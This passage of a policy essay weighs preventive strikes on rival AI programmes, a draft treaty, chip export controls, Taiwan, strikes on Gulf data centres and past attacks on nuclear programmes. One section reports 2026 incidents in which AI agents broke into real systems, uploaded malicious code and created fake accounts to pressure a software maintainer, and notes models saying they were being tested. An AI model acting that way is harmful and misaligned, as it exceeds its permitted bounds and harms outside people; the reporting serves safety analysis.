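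MIRI researchers have since turned the idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Members would keep any group of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored building. They could keep using existing AI but would postpone superintelligence, and whatever abundance depends on it, potentially for decades.

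Article XII of the draft treaty, "Protective Actions", allows a member to sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its hardware if there is credible evidence that the project is trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions. It must publish its reasons for attacking and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. A country that leaves the treaty can still be a target.

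The draft treaty bases all this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack. Members could agree among themselves to treat it as one, but a country outside the treaty has not agreed to that or promised not to retaliate. The treaty's Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but its first members would be the United States and China, the two states most likely to have carried it out.

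Katzke and Futerman share much of MIRI's alarm but doubt that enforcing a treaty would require airstrikes. They argue that if leaders understood how dangerous a race was, the prospect of war might be enough to keep them to an agreement. Rendall and colleagues also favour cooperation and would start with joint research on safety.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In June 2026 an agent made by OpenAI broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

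Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

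A British case suggests that the simulation story may not fully explain the models' behavior. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a replay of the scenario, in which telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave otherwise.

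These cases give the first premise moderate support, because capable organisations that were paying attention to safety still failed to keep their agents within bounds. But none of the incidents involved anything close to a superintelligence, and the premise requires an AI that people cannot bring back under control. Experts disagree about how likely that is. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent.

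Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that anyone who fears that a country could use superintelligence to conquer others should also fear loss of control. They think dominance would require a sudden leap in capability, which would leave developers very little time to work out how to control the AI. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it.

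The Medicare breach directly supports part of the second premise, because an American company's agent did harm in Australia, a friendly country on the other side of the world. But the breach was minor and did not threaten Australia's survival, and Australia responded by planning tighter regulation. An uncontrolled AI of moderate ability might do most of its damage at home, for example by disrupting its own country's power grid. The premise is much more convincing for an AI that could copy itself onto computers around the world, as Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could easily do.

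### How long a state could wait

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state might act too late if it waits until its rival's AI programme has clearly gone wrong. A company might make 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, ten years of AI development would fit into one. They think a country that lost control during such a process could not go back to a safer version and try again.

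Delay is also a problem if progress is slower. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 of the same chips in five years. Satellites can spot a site with 100,000 chips, but 400 might fit in an ordinary office building.

However, a strike would probably only buy time. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The same reasoning applies if bombing forces one of them to stop. The third premise therefore supports a worldwide halt better than it supports an attack on one rival.

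Even a small chance of catastrophe can seem to justify an extremely dangerous attack. Suppose a leader considers human extinction ten times as bad as a nuclear war, and thinks a strike on a rival's AI programme would eliminate a 1 per cent chance of extinction. By that reckoning, the strike would justify up to a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war. Yet there is a 99 per cent chance that the programme would not have caused extinction if left alone.

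### Disbelief, pretexts and rushed rebuilding

Many leaders may never reason this way because they do not believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect this disbelief to restrain preventive war, but also to make a real loss of control easier to miss. The most dangerous combination may be one government that believes in the threat and another that doesn't, because the second sees its data centre as harmless, assumes that nobody would risk war over it, and keeps building. Yudkowsky argues in his addendum that governments that believe in the threat should state very clearly in advance what they would attack. He thinks this would matter even if they were wrong about the danger.

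The target would also have reason to doubt that safety was the real motive, because a strike to prevent loss of control would hit the same buildings as a strike to preserve a technological lead. CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. Chinese officials who read both recommendations could reasonably conclude that Washington mainly objected to China owning AGI. The MIRI draft forbids attacks for ulterior purposes, but a state would be far more believable if it had stopped its own programme than if it had only signed this clause.

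An attack could also make loss of control more likely. Suppose a careful rival has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. After a strike, it rebuilds in secret and skips safety tests to make up the lost time, which raises the chance to 25 per cent. The strike reduces the danger only if it has more than a 60 per cent chance of ending the programme for good. These figures are invented, but Rendall and colleagues expect that secrecy and racing would take time away from safety research and make it harder for rivals to cooperate on it.

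### A reason to agree

Since the danger threatens both sides, it may be a better reason for agreement than for attack. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a *trust dilemma*, with the same structure as the stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back from superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of holding back too. Even very imperfect verification could provide that much confidence.

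The result depends heavily on how leaders value the alternatives. If being left behind is worth −10 instead of 0, a state needs to be 58 per cent confident that its rival will not race. A leader who does not believe in loss of control might value racing alone at 12 and would then race whatever the rival did, so the agreement depends on both governments believing in the danger.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that rivals share what they learn about AI safety, a step that requires less trust. Each has a reason to do so, because no state benefits if its rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing AI safety methods may be more awkward, because an AI that reliably follows instructions is also a better weapon.

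American and Chinese officials have tried to discuss these risks. According to Fudan University, their leaders agreed in November 2023 to begin a dialogue on AI, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the talks made no meaningful progress. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

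Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in The Standard, said they had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. In *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, the Washington think tank CSIS called the discussion of AI surprisingly muted and noted that China had given no date for the dialogue.

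During Xi's visit to the United States in September, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The next round of talks was due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

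An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but only if the warning arrives quickly. The three months Australia waited would be far too long. The channel also would not limit what either country builds. A larger bargain would probably face the same disagreement that spoiled the Geneva talks, since the Carnegie Endowment thinks the United States should reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

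## Competition for chips, energy and skilled people before abundance arrives

Building the AI that would bring abundance takes chips, electricity and skilled people now. All three are scarce, and a few places hold most of the supply. A government could accept everything Drexler says about the long run and still compete hard for chips now, as the dispute over export controls at the Geneva talks suggests.

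Waiting for the shortages to pass is expensive. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life. Doubling the price of its electricity would cost it less. A state that expects the first country with very capable AI to dominate the others has even more reason to hurry than a company does. Because everyone expects abundance later, they all try to buy chips, energy and skilled labour at once, which makes them scarcer now.

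### Who has the computing power

The United States and China face different shortages. The table combines estimates from Phillips-Robins and colleagues with projections from CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, 2025 | about 75% | 14% |
| AI chips in use, end of 2025 (CSIS projection) | 14.3 million | 4.6 million |
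| AI chips produced, 2025 (United States = 100) | 100 | 1–4 |
| Electricity generated, 2024 (United States = 1) | 1 | nearly 2.5 |

The European Union has less than 5 per cent of the computing power. China can't make many chips, but it has more than enough electricity and land to run all the chips it can plausibly make.

The Chinese total in the second row is uncertain. It includes 1.9 million chips from Huawei over two years, which looks high compared with the Carnegie estimate of Chinese production, and it leaves out smuggled chips. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the size used for the largest American training runs when CSIS made its estimate, would use only about 2 per cent of China's stock.

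This gets harder as models grow. CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. Three million would be about a fifth of the American stock in the table and nearly two-thirds of the Chinese stock. A Chinese leader who believed this forecast would think that China can compete now but may not be able to later, which gives a state a preventive motive. According to CSIS, the controls are meant to raise the cost of competing until improvised clusters are no longer enough.

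CSIS also expects China to hide its largest clusters, perhaps inside energy-hungry sites such as aluminium smelters, and thinks the United States might learn of a breakthrough only a year or two later. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, a rival that expects such concealment may act without proof. Rendall and colleagues offer some reassurance, judging that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Beijing may see the chip shortage mainly as a brake on its economy.

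### Export controls and China's replies

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, tightening the rules at some times and loosening them at others. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, relaxed its policy on Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

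Chinese companies that could not buy chips could still rent them in other countries' data centres, and BIS (2026) says its new rule is meant to stop this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November to supply chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, less than 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think chips reach China through these countries.

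Many restricted chips probably reach China anyway. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there, about seven times the capacity OpenAI was running at its flagship site in Abilene, Texas, in December 2025. Part of their evidence is that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records exporting to China. Taiwan records a server's first destination while China records its country of origin, so a server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures. They acknowledge that ordinary servers account for some of the gap, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit suggest that many of the servers were for AI.

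China had already retaliated against earlier American restrictions in August 2026, when it tightened export controls on drones and their key components, began a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on its countermeasures list, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). Drone parts are a well-chosen target if numbers decide future battles, as the RAND researchers expect. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that, after the November rule, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American measures "typical economic coercion". The commerce ministry threatened further countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

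Each government can describe its actions as defence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to keep a clear lead, partly because a close race would tempt them to cut corners on safety. That lead is, from Beijing's perspective, a shift in power that its rivals are causing deliberately.

### Taiwan's factories

Most of the advanced chips that both countries want come from Taiwan. A 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated that the island had 92 per cent of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing capacity in 2019. TSMC, which owns these factories, has since opened one in Arizona, so Taiwan's share has probably fallen, but nobody could replace the Taiwanese factories quickly.

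One view is that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island from attack. The journalist Craig Addison argued this in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*, and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the same phrase in 2021. An attack would wreck an industry that China's own economy relies on and give the United States a strong reason to defend Taiwan. China also could not expect to keep the factories running if it captured them, because they need foreign machines, materials and engineers.

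The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in his newsletter *Stratechery* in 2025 that the export controls undermine this protection. If China can't get the chips, it loses less when the factories stop, while its rival loses as much as before.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Taiwan makes 100 units of AI chips a year, of which China gets 30 and the United States and its friends get 70. China makes another 5 at home, and its rivals make another 10 outside Taiwan. If the Taiwanese factories stop, China's supply falls from 35 units to 5 and its rivals' from 80 to 10. China loses most of its chips and still has half as many as its rivals, about the same ratio as before.

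Now suppose export controls cut China's purchases to 2 and its rivals buy the other 98. China has 7 units a year and its rivals have 108, an advantage of 15 to one. If the factories stop, China loses only 2 units and its rivals' advantage drops to two to one. On this measure alone, a stoppage that offered China no advantage before the controls would now benefit it.

Stopping new production in Taiwan would help China less than it seems, because American companies would keep the chips they already own. On CSIS's figures, it would freeze their lead at about three to one, and since operators replace their chips every three to six years, that lead would take years to shrink. China also still gets a lot from Taiwan, including ordinary chips for phones and cars and most of its smuggled AI chips. Thompson's argument therefore implies that smuggling helps to keep the peace and that the November rule,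 if it works, makes Taiwan slightly less safe.

Invading Taiwan would put more than the chip supply at risk. An invasion could fail, would probably bring severe sanctions, and might mean war with a nuclear power. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than its interest in AI, so an invasion could happen even if Taiwan made no chips. Thompson's argument seems more worrying for actions short of invasion. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, so a blockade could slow or stop the factories without a landing, and China could try to control how severe it was. A leader who would never invade to deny America chips might still take less care to keep a crisis from interrupting the supply.

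New chip factories in America make the Taiwanese ones less valuable as a target, but they also weaken the American interest in protecting the island. The most dangerous period would be after export controls have cut China off from advanced chips but before the United States has built a substitute for Taiwan's factories.

### Electricity and the attraction of the Gulf

The largest planned data centres will draw several gigawatts, and one gigawatt is the output of a typical nuclear power station. According to the Carnegie paper, a 5-gigawatt cluster will use more electricity than London does on average. Most grids lack that much spare capacity and are not adding it fast enough to meet demand.

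The trouble in America is mostly getting electricity to the site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that connecting a new power source to the grid took five years on average in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and users, take more than two years to arrive and sometimes five. Many companies have bought gas turbines and made their own power, but GE Vernova, one of the biggest turbine manufacturers, has sold its whole output through 2028.

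States have less reason to fight over electricity than over chips. A power station in Texas takes nothing away from China, and neither country could capture much of the other's supply. Electrical equipment could still be a source of conflict, because China makes many critical transformer parts and could withhold them.

The shortage matters for security mainly because it changes where companies build. In the United Arab Emirates, officials can tell state-owned utilities to give AI priority, and a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to operation, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The Carnegie model ranks the Emirates first among ten countries as a place to build, before adjusting for the war with Iran. Companies that went there to avoid queues elsewhere were within range of Iranian drones.

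### Data centres hit in the war with Iran

Reports that Iran hit data centres in the Gulf are true, at least for the first attacks. Early on 1 March 2026, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged shortly afterwards, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Amazon confirmed the two direct hits and said that a drone had struck close to the Bahrain site. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, quotes Amazon's description of structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from fighting the fires. Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region.

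In April the disruption spread to a second group of data centres in Bahrain and took Amazon's whole operation there offline. On 15 September the company said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. It had designed the system to survive the loss of one zone, but the damage in Bahrain reached several. Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

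Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any war. He cites Iran's Fars News Agency, which said the Bahrain attack aimed to identify the part such centres played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but nobody has said publicly whether the strikes affected that use.

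Later claims are much less certain. Kamiar's *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that on 21 July the Revolutionary Guards said cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, in reply to an American attack on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for this, and the site had already been offline for months. Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* describes another claim, in which the stated motive was assassinations.

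Iran was retaliating against an enemy's computing, and does not seem to have been trying to stop anyone from reaching AGI. But the attacks removed some doubt about whether a state would bomb a commercial data centre, and showed how little force it takes to disable one. Cooling units and generators stand in the open, and a data centre without cooling has to shut down.

The war has already changed what people build in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that $100 million of war insurance there costs $5 million, a nineteenfold rise. Iran has threatened a planned $30 billion site in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and others. According to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE government is redesigning the 5-gigawatt project that includes the site. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*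 (Stan, 2026) describes the new plan as a scattered network of smaller, hardened sites instead of one ten-square-mile campus.

Spreading AI chips across dozens of bunkers is sensible, but if the great powers copied the practice, each would find the others' AI much harder to monitor. Inspectors can track chips more easily on one enormous campus than in dozens of bunkers, and bunkers also look more military than warehouses.

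### Keeping engineers at home

Governments can't stockpile engineers, but they can make it difficult for them to leave or to work for a rival. US rules issued in October 2022 barred US citizens and residents from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or that American officials might detain them. Around the same time, Taiwan was investigating 11 Chinese companies on suspicion of illegally poaching engineers.

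The United States has also made it harder for foreigners to come. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B visa, which many technology companies use to hire from abroad. China trains more science and engineering PhDs each year than the United States does, so the United States has more to lose if skilled people stay in their home countries.

Skilled people, such as chip engineers, are scarce partly because they take years to train. Scientists who meet at conferences learn roughly what the other side is working on, so travel restrictions that keep them apart also leave governments guessing.

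The shortage of skilled people may be the first of the three that AI relieves, because AI can already do some of the work of researchers and programmers. But AI runs on chips and electricity, so a laboratory that replaces a thousand engineers with software then bids for more compute instead of people.

### Will the shortages end?

An optimist can reasonably expect supply to catch up, because high prices encourage new factories and power stations, and advanced AI could help design and run them. AI might also spread production around the world. That would do more for peace than low prices, since Taiwan would be a much less tempting target if twenty countries could make the same chips.

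Whether more supply would end the competition depends on why buyers want the chips. A hospital that needs 1,000 chips to read its scans stops buying when it has them, but no fixed number is enough for a state that wants more than its rival.

Suppose two states compete for a prize worth $400 billion, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of the chips they buy. By the same reasoning as in the contest over arms, each spends a quarter of the prize, or $100 billion. If factories make 10 million chips a year and only these two states buy them, the price is $20,000. Doubling production cuts the price to $10,000, but each state still spends $100 billion and their chances stay even.

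If the value of winning also grows, the price of chips may not fall. Suppose production doubles while the value of winning quadruples to $1.6 trillion. Each state then spends $400 billion, and the price of a chip doubles to $40,000, for the hospital as well as for the states.

The present shortage is weak evidence that states behave this way. America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, mostly because they expect customers to pay for the results, and they would probably be short of chips and transformers even without a rivalry with China. Companies also buy to get ahead of each other, since a better model takes customers from a worse one, but that kind of rivalry rarely leads to war. If commercial demand mainly causes the shortages, they should ease as new factories open, as shortages have in other booms.

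Competition for chips, energy and skilled people is less likely to ease if governments come to believe a decisive strategic advantage is within reach, because the value of winning could then grow faster than anyone can build factories. More chips would still make two rival countries richer, but neither could make itself safe by buying more while the other did the same.

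## Past strikes on rival weapons programmes

The closest precedent for attacking a rival's AI programme is attacking its nuclear programme. Governments have done this, or come close, since 1942, usually with poor information about what the rival was building and why.

### The overall record

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. It found that this was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. The link with earlier violence was statistically strong, and other researchers got the same figure when they reran the analysis in 2020.

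The number of past attacks depends on whether one includes those made during wars. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) finds more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on the nuclear programmes of states without nuclear weapons, most of them during wars that had other causes. For instance, the Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway that supplied the German programme, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counted only two peacetime strikes by then, both by Israel.

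Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* counts 70 operations between 1940 and 2023 because it includes sabotage, cyberattacks and killings, as well as targets that already had nuclear weapons. She wrote for Lawfare that assassination has been the most common method, followed by airstrikes. She sees a slight upward trend, with 15 operations in the early 2020s, more than in all of the 1980s. But many of the recent cases are only suspected Israeli operations, and the total is much lower without them.

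Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held states back, which seems to conflict with some individual cases. Fuhrmann thinks the expected military cost was one reason the United States did not bomb China or North Korea. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, and fear of condemnation was one reason India never carried it out. The conflict may be partly because the study covers discussions of attacks as well as attacks, and a government afraid of retaliation can still spend months discussing one. The study also leaves out targets that had nuclear weapons, so it provides little evidence about whether nuclear retaliation deters.

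### The United States and China, 1963–64

President Kennedy saw a Chinese nuclear test as likely to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s", one of his advisers recalled. He thought aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's facilities, since "they've only got a couple".

His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed this as mere talk. But Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show that officials began contingency plans for air attacks and, after talks with a senior Taiwanese general, considered a raid by Taiwanese commandos. According to Fuhrmann, the options also included tactical nuclear weapons.

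American intelligence had little information about China's nuclear programme. It had no satellite photographs of China until August 1960, and the most important sites were so far inland that U-2 spy planes had trouble reaching them. Analysts assumed that China would make its first bomb from plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had, but China used enriched uranium. Even a completely successful raid on the plutonium reactor could have left the first Chinese bomb more or less on schedule.

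Late in 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department official, analysed what a Chinese bomb would change and concluded that it would change little. His study, quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), argued that even intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry" between China and the far stronger United States. A State Department study from October 1963, described by the National Security Archive, also recognised that the bomb had "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack.

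Kennedy had wanted to act with the Soviet Union against China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev rebuffed him. By the summer of 1964 Lyndon Johnson was president, had an election to win and wanted no confrontation. China tested its bomb on 16 October. His administration tried to slow further progress with trade controls and kept force in reserve in case China attacked a neighbour.

The analyst's judgement has held up fairly well. China has had nuclear weapons for more than sixty years without using them, and Richard Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the first test. But Kennedy had some reason to worry, since those weapons would now limit what the United States could do in a war over Taiwan.

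The case also fits the security dilemma closely, because American forces meant to protect Taiwan gave China a reason to pursue the weapons programme that Kennedy later considered destroying. Mao authorised the programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. A second crisis in 1958 and the presence of American nuclear weapons on Taiwan made him more certain of his decision.

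### China again in 1969, and North Korea in 1994

In 1969, five years after refusing to join an American strike, the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites itself. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri River that March. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. Fuhrmann counts this as a strike that Moscow seriously considered, though the threat may have been partly a bluff to make China negotiate.

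China had tested a hydrogen bomb by then but had few ways of delivering one. A Soviet strike could probably have destroyed most of its weapons, but planners could not be sure of destroying all of them. China also had an enormous army along a very long border. Moscow did not attack, and border talks began in October.

The North Korean crisis began when IAEA inspectors found irregularities at the country's nuclear plants. North Korea then announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, the American defence secretary in 1994, later said he and his colleagues had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". North Korea had no usable nuclear weapon, but it had a great deal of artillery within range of Seoul.

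The two governments instead reached a deal called the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, twelve years after the crisis. That delay compares well with those achieved by bombing elsewhere, although North Korea kept working secretly on enrichment. It still has its artillery and now has nuclear weapons too, so the option Perry considered is much more dangerous than it was then.

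### Osirak, 1981

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied for peaceful purposes and the IAEA was inspecting. Iranian jets had bombed it in September 1980, soon after Iraq invaded Iran, but did only minor damage. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and that "another Holocaust" would have followed. His fear had some basis, since Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. But in 1981 Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate.

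In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid, long cited as proof that bombing works, triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, partly because France stopped helping. The programme was grossly inefficient, but Iraq was still on the threshold of a weapons capability ten years later.

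A raid can delay a state's weapons programme and also make the state more likely to pursue a bomb. Suppose a state has a 30 per cent chance of trying to build a bomb and would need five years to do it. A raid extends that to twelve years but raises the chance that the state tries to 90 per cent. Ten years after the raid, the chance that the state has a bomb is zero instead of 30 per cent, but after fifteen years it is 90 per cent. Whether the raid was a good idea depends on what the attacker does before the twelve years are up.

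Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor did not end Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq lost the programme because it invaded Kuwait in 1990, which led to a war with the United States and then to inspections. American bombing in that war missed many of its targets, and Fuhrmann notes that some nuclear sites escaped because the United States didn't know about them. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Inspectors were visiting Iraq's most important reactor in 1980, but by 1990 nobody outside Iraq knew where much of the work was going on.

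Iraq might have started a weapons programme even if Israel had left Osirak alone, because Saddam Hussein had many other reasons to want a bomb, including the war with Iran. The Iraqi sources can show what he had decided by 1981, but not whether he would have started a programme by 1985 without the strike.

### Syria, 2007

In September 2007 Israel also bombed a reactor that North Korea was helping Syria build at al-Kibar. The reactor was not yet running. Israel had first asked the United States to bomb it, but President Bush refused. He wrote in his memoir that destroying it would have been easy but that attacking a sovereign country without warning "would create severe blowback".

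Few leaders condemned Israel for the strike, and Syria did not retaliate. Syria bulldozed the site, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more about it, and as far as anyone knows it never tried again.

The raid on al-Kibar is the strongest evidence for preventive strikes. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that Syria, like Iraq in 1981, had put its programme in one place and relied on foreign help. But Syria was much poorer and weaker than Iraq, and it fell into civil war within four years, so the raid doesn't fully explain why Syria never built a bomb.

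### Sabotage in Iran

The best-known attempt to stop a programme without open force is Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and became public in 2010. The plant used thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges to enrich uranium. The worm changed their speed until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings, and probably destroyed about a thousand of them. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted to the attack, but few experts doubt that they were responsible.

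A computer worm appeals to attackers because it kills nobody, and the victim may take months to notice the attack and may never be able to prove who did it. Israel is also widely believed to have killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, including, in 2020, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who led Iran's weapons work.

Neither method delayed Iran's programme for long. Iran replaced the centrifuges within months, and Horschig cites research suggesting that Stuxnet encouraged it to continue. She concludes from the wider evidence that cyberattacks delay programmes but rarely stop them, and that killing scientists has modest success at best. Sabotage did postpone a choice between war and acceptance, and for some years it left room for diplomacy. Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran went on to enrich uranium well beyond those limits.

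### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later by bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel called its attack pre-emptive, but Levy would call it preventive because Iran had no nuclear weapon to launch. American intelligence agencies had judged that March that Iran was not building a bomb. But Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, which is far more than power stations need and close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons, so it could have built a bomb quickly if it had decided to.

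In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear programme was less likely than news coverage implied, because Iran and Israel had never fought a war and the programme was spread over so many sites that bombing was unlikely to work. Their theory held up better than their forecast, since such strikes usually follow violence between the two countries, and Iran and Israel fired missiles directly at each other in 2024, the year before the attack. The number of sites turned out not to be much of a deterrent.

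President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed it by a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first war ended, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

By August, after five months of strikes, the main sites were badly damaged, but Iran might still have had enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent for up to ten bombs if processed further, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). In late October, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that he saw no sign of Iran repairing the sites hit in either year. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) gives the remaining stockpile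 as 440.9 kilograms.

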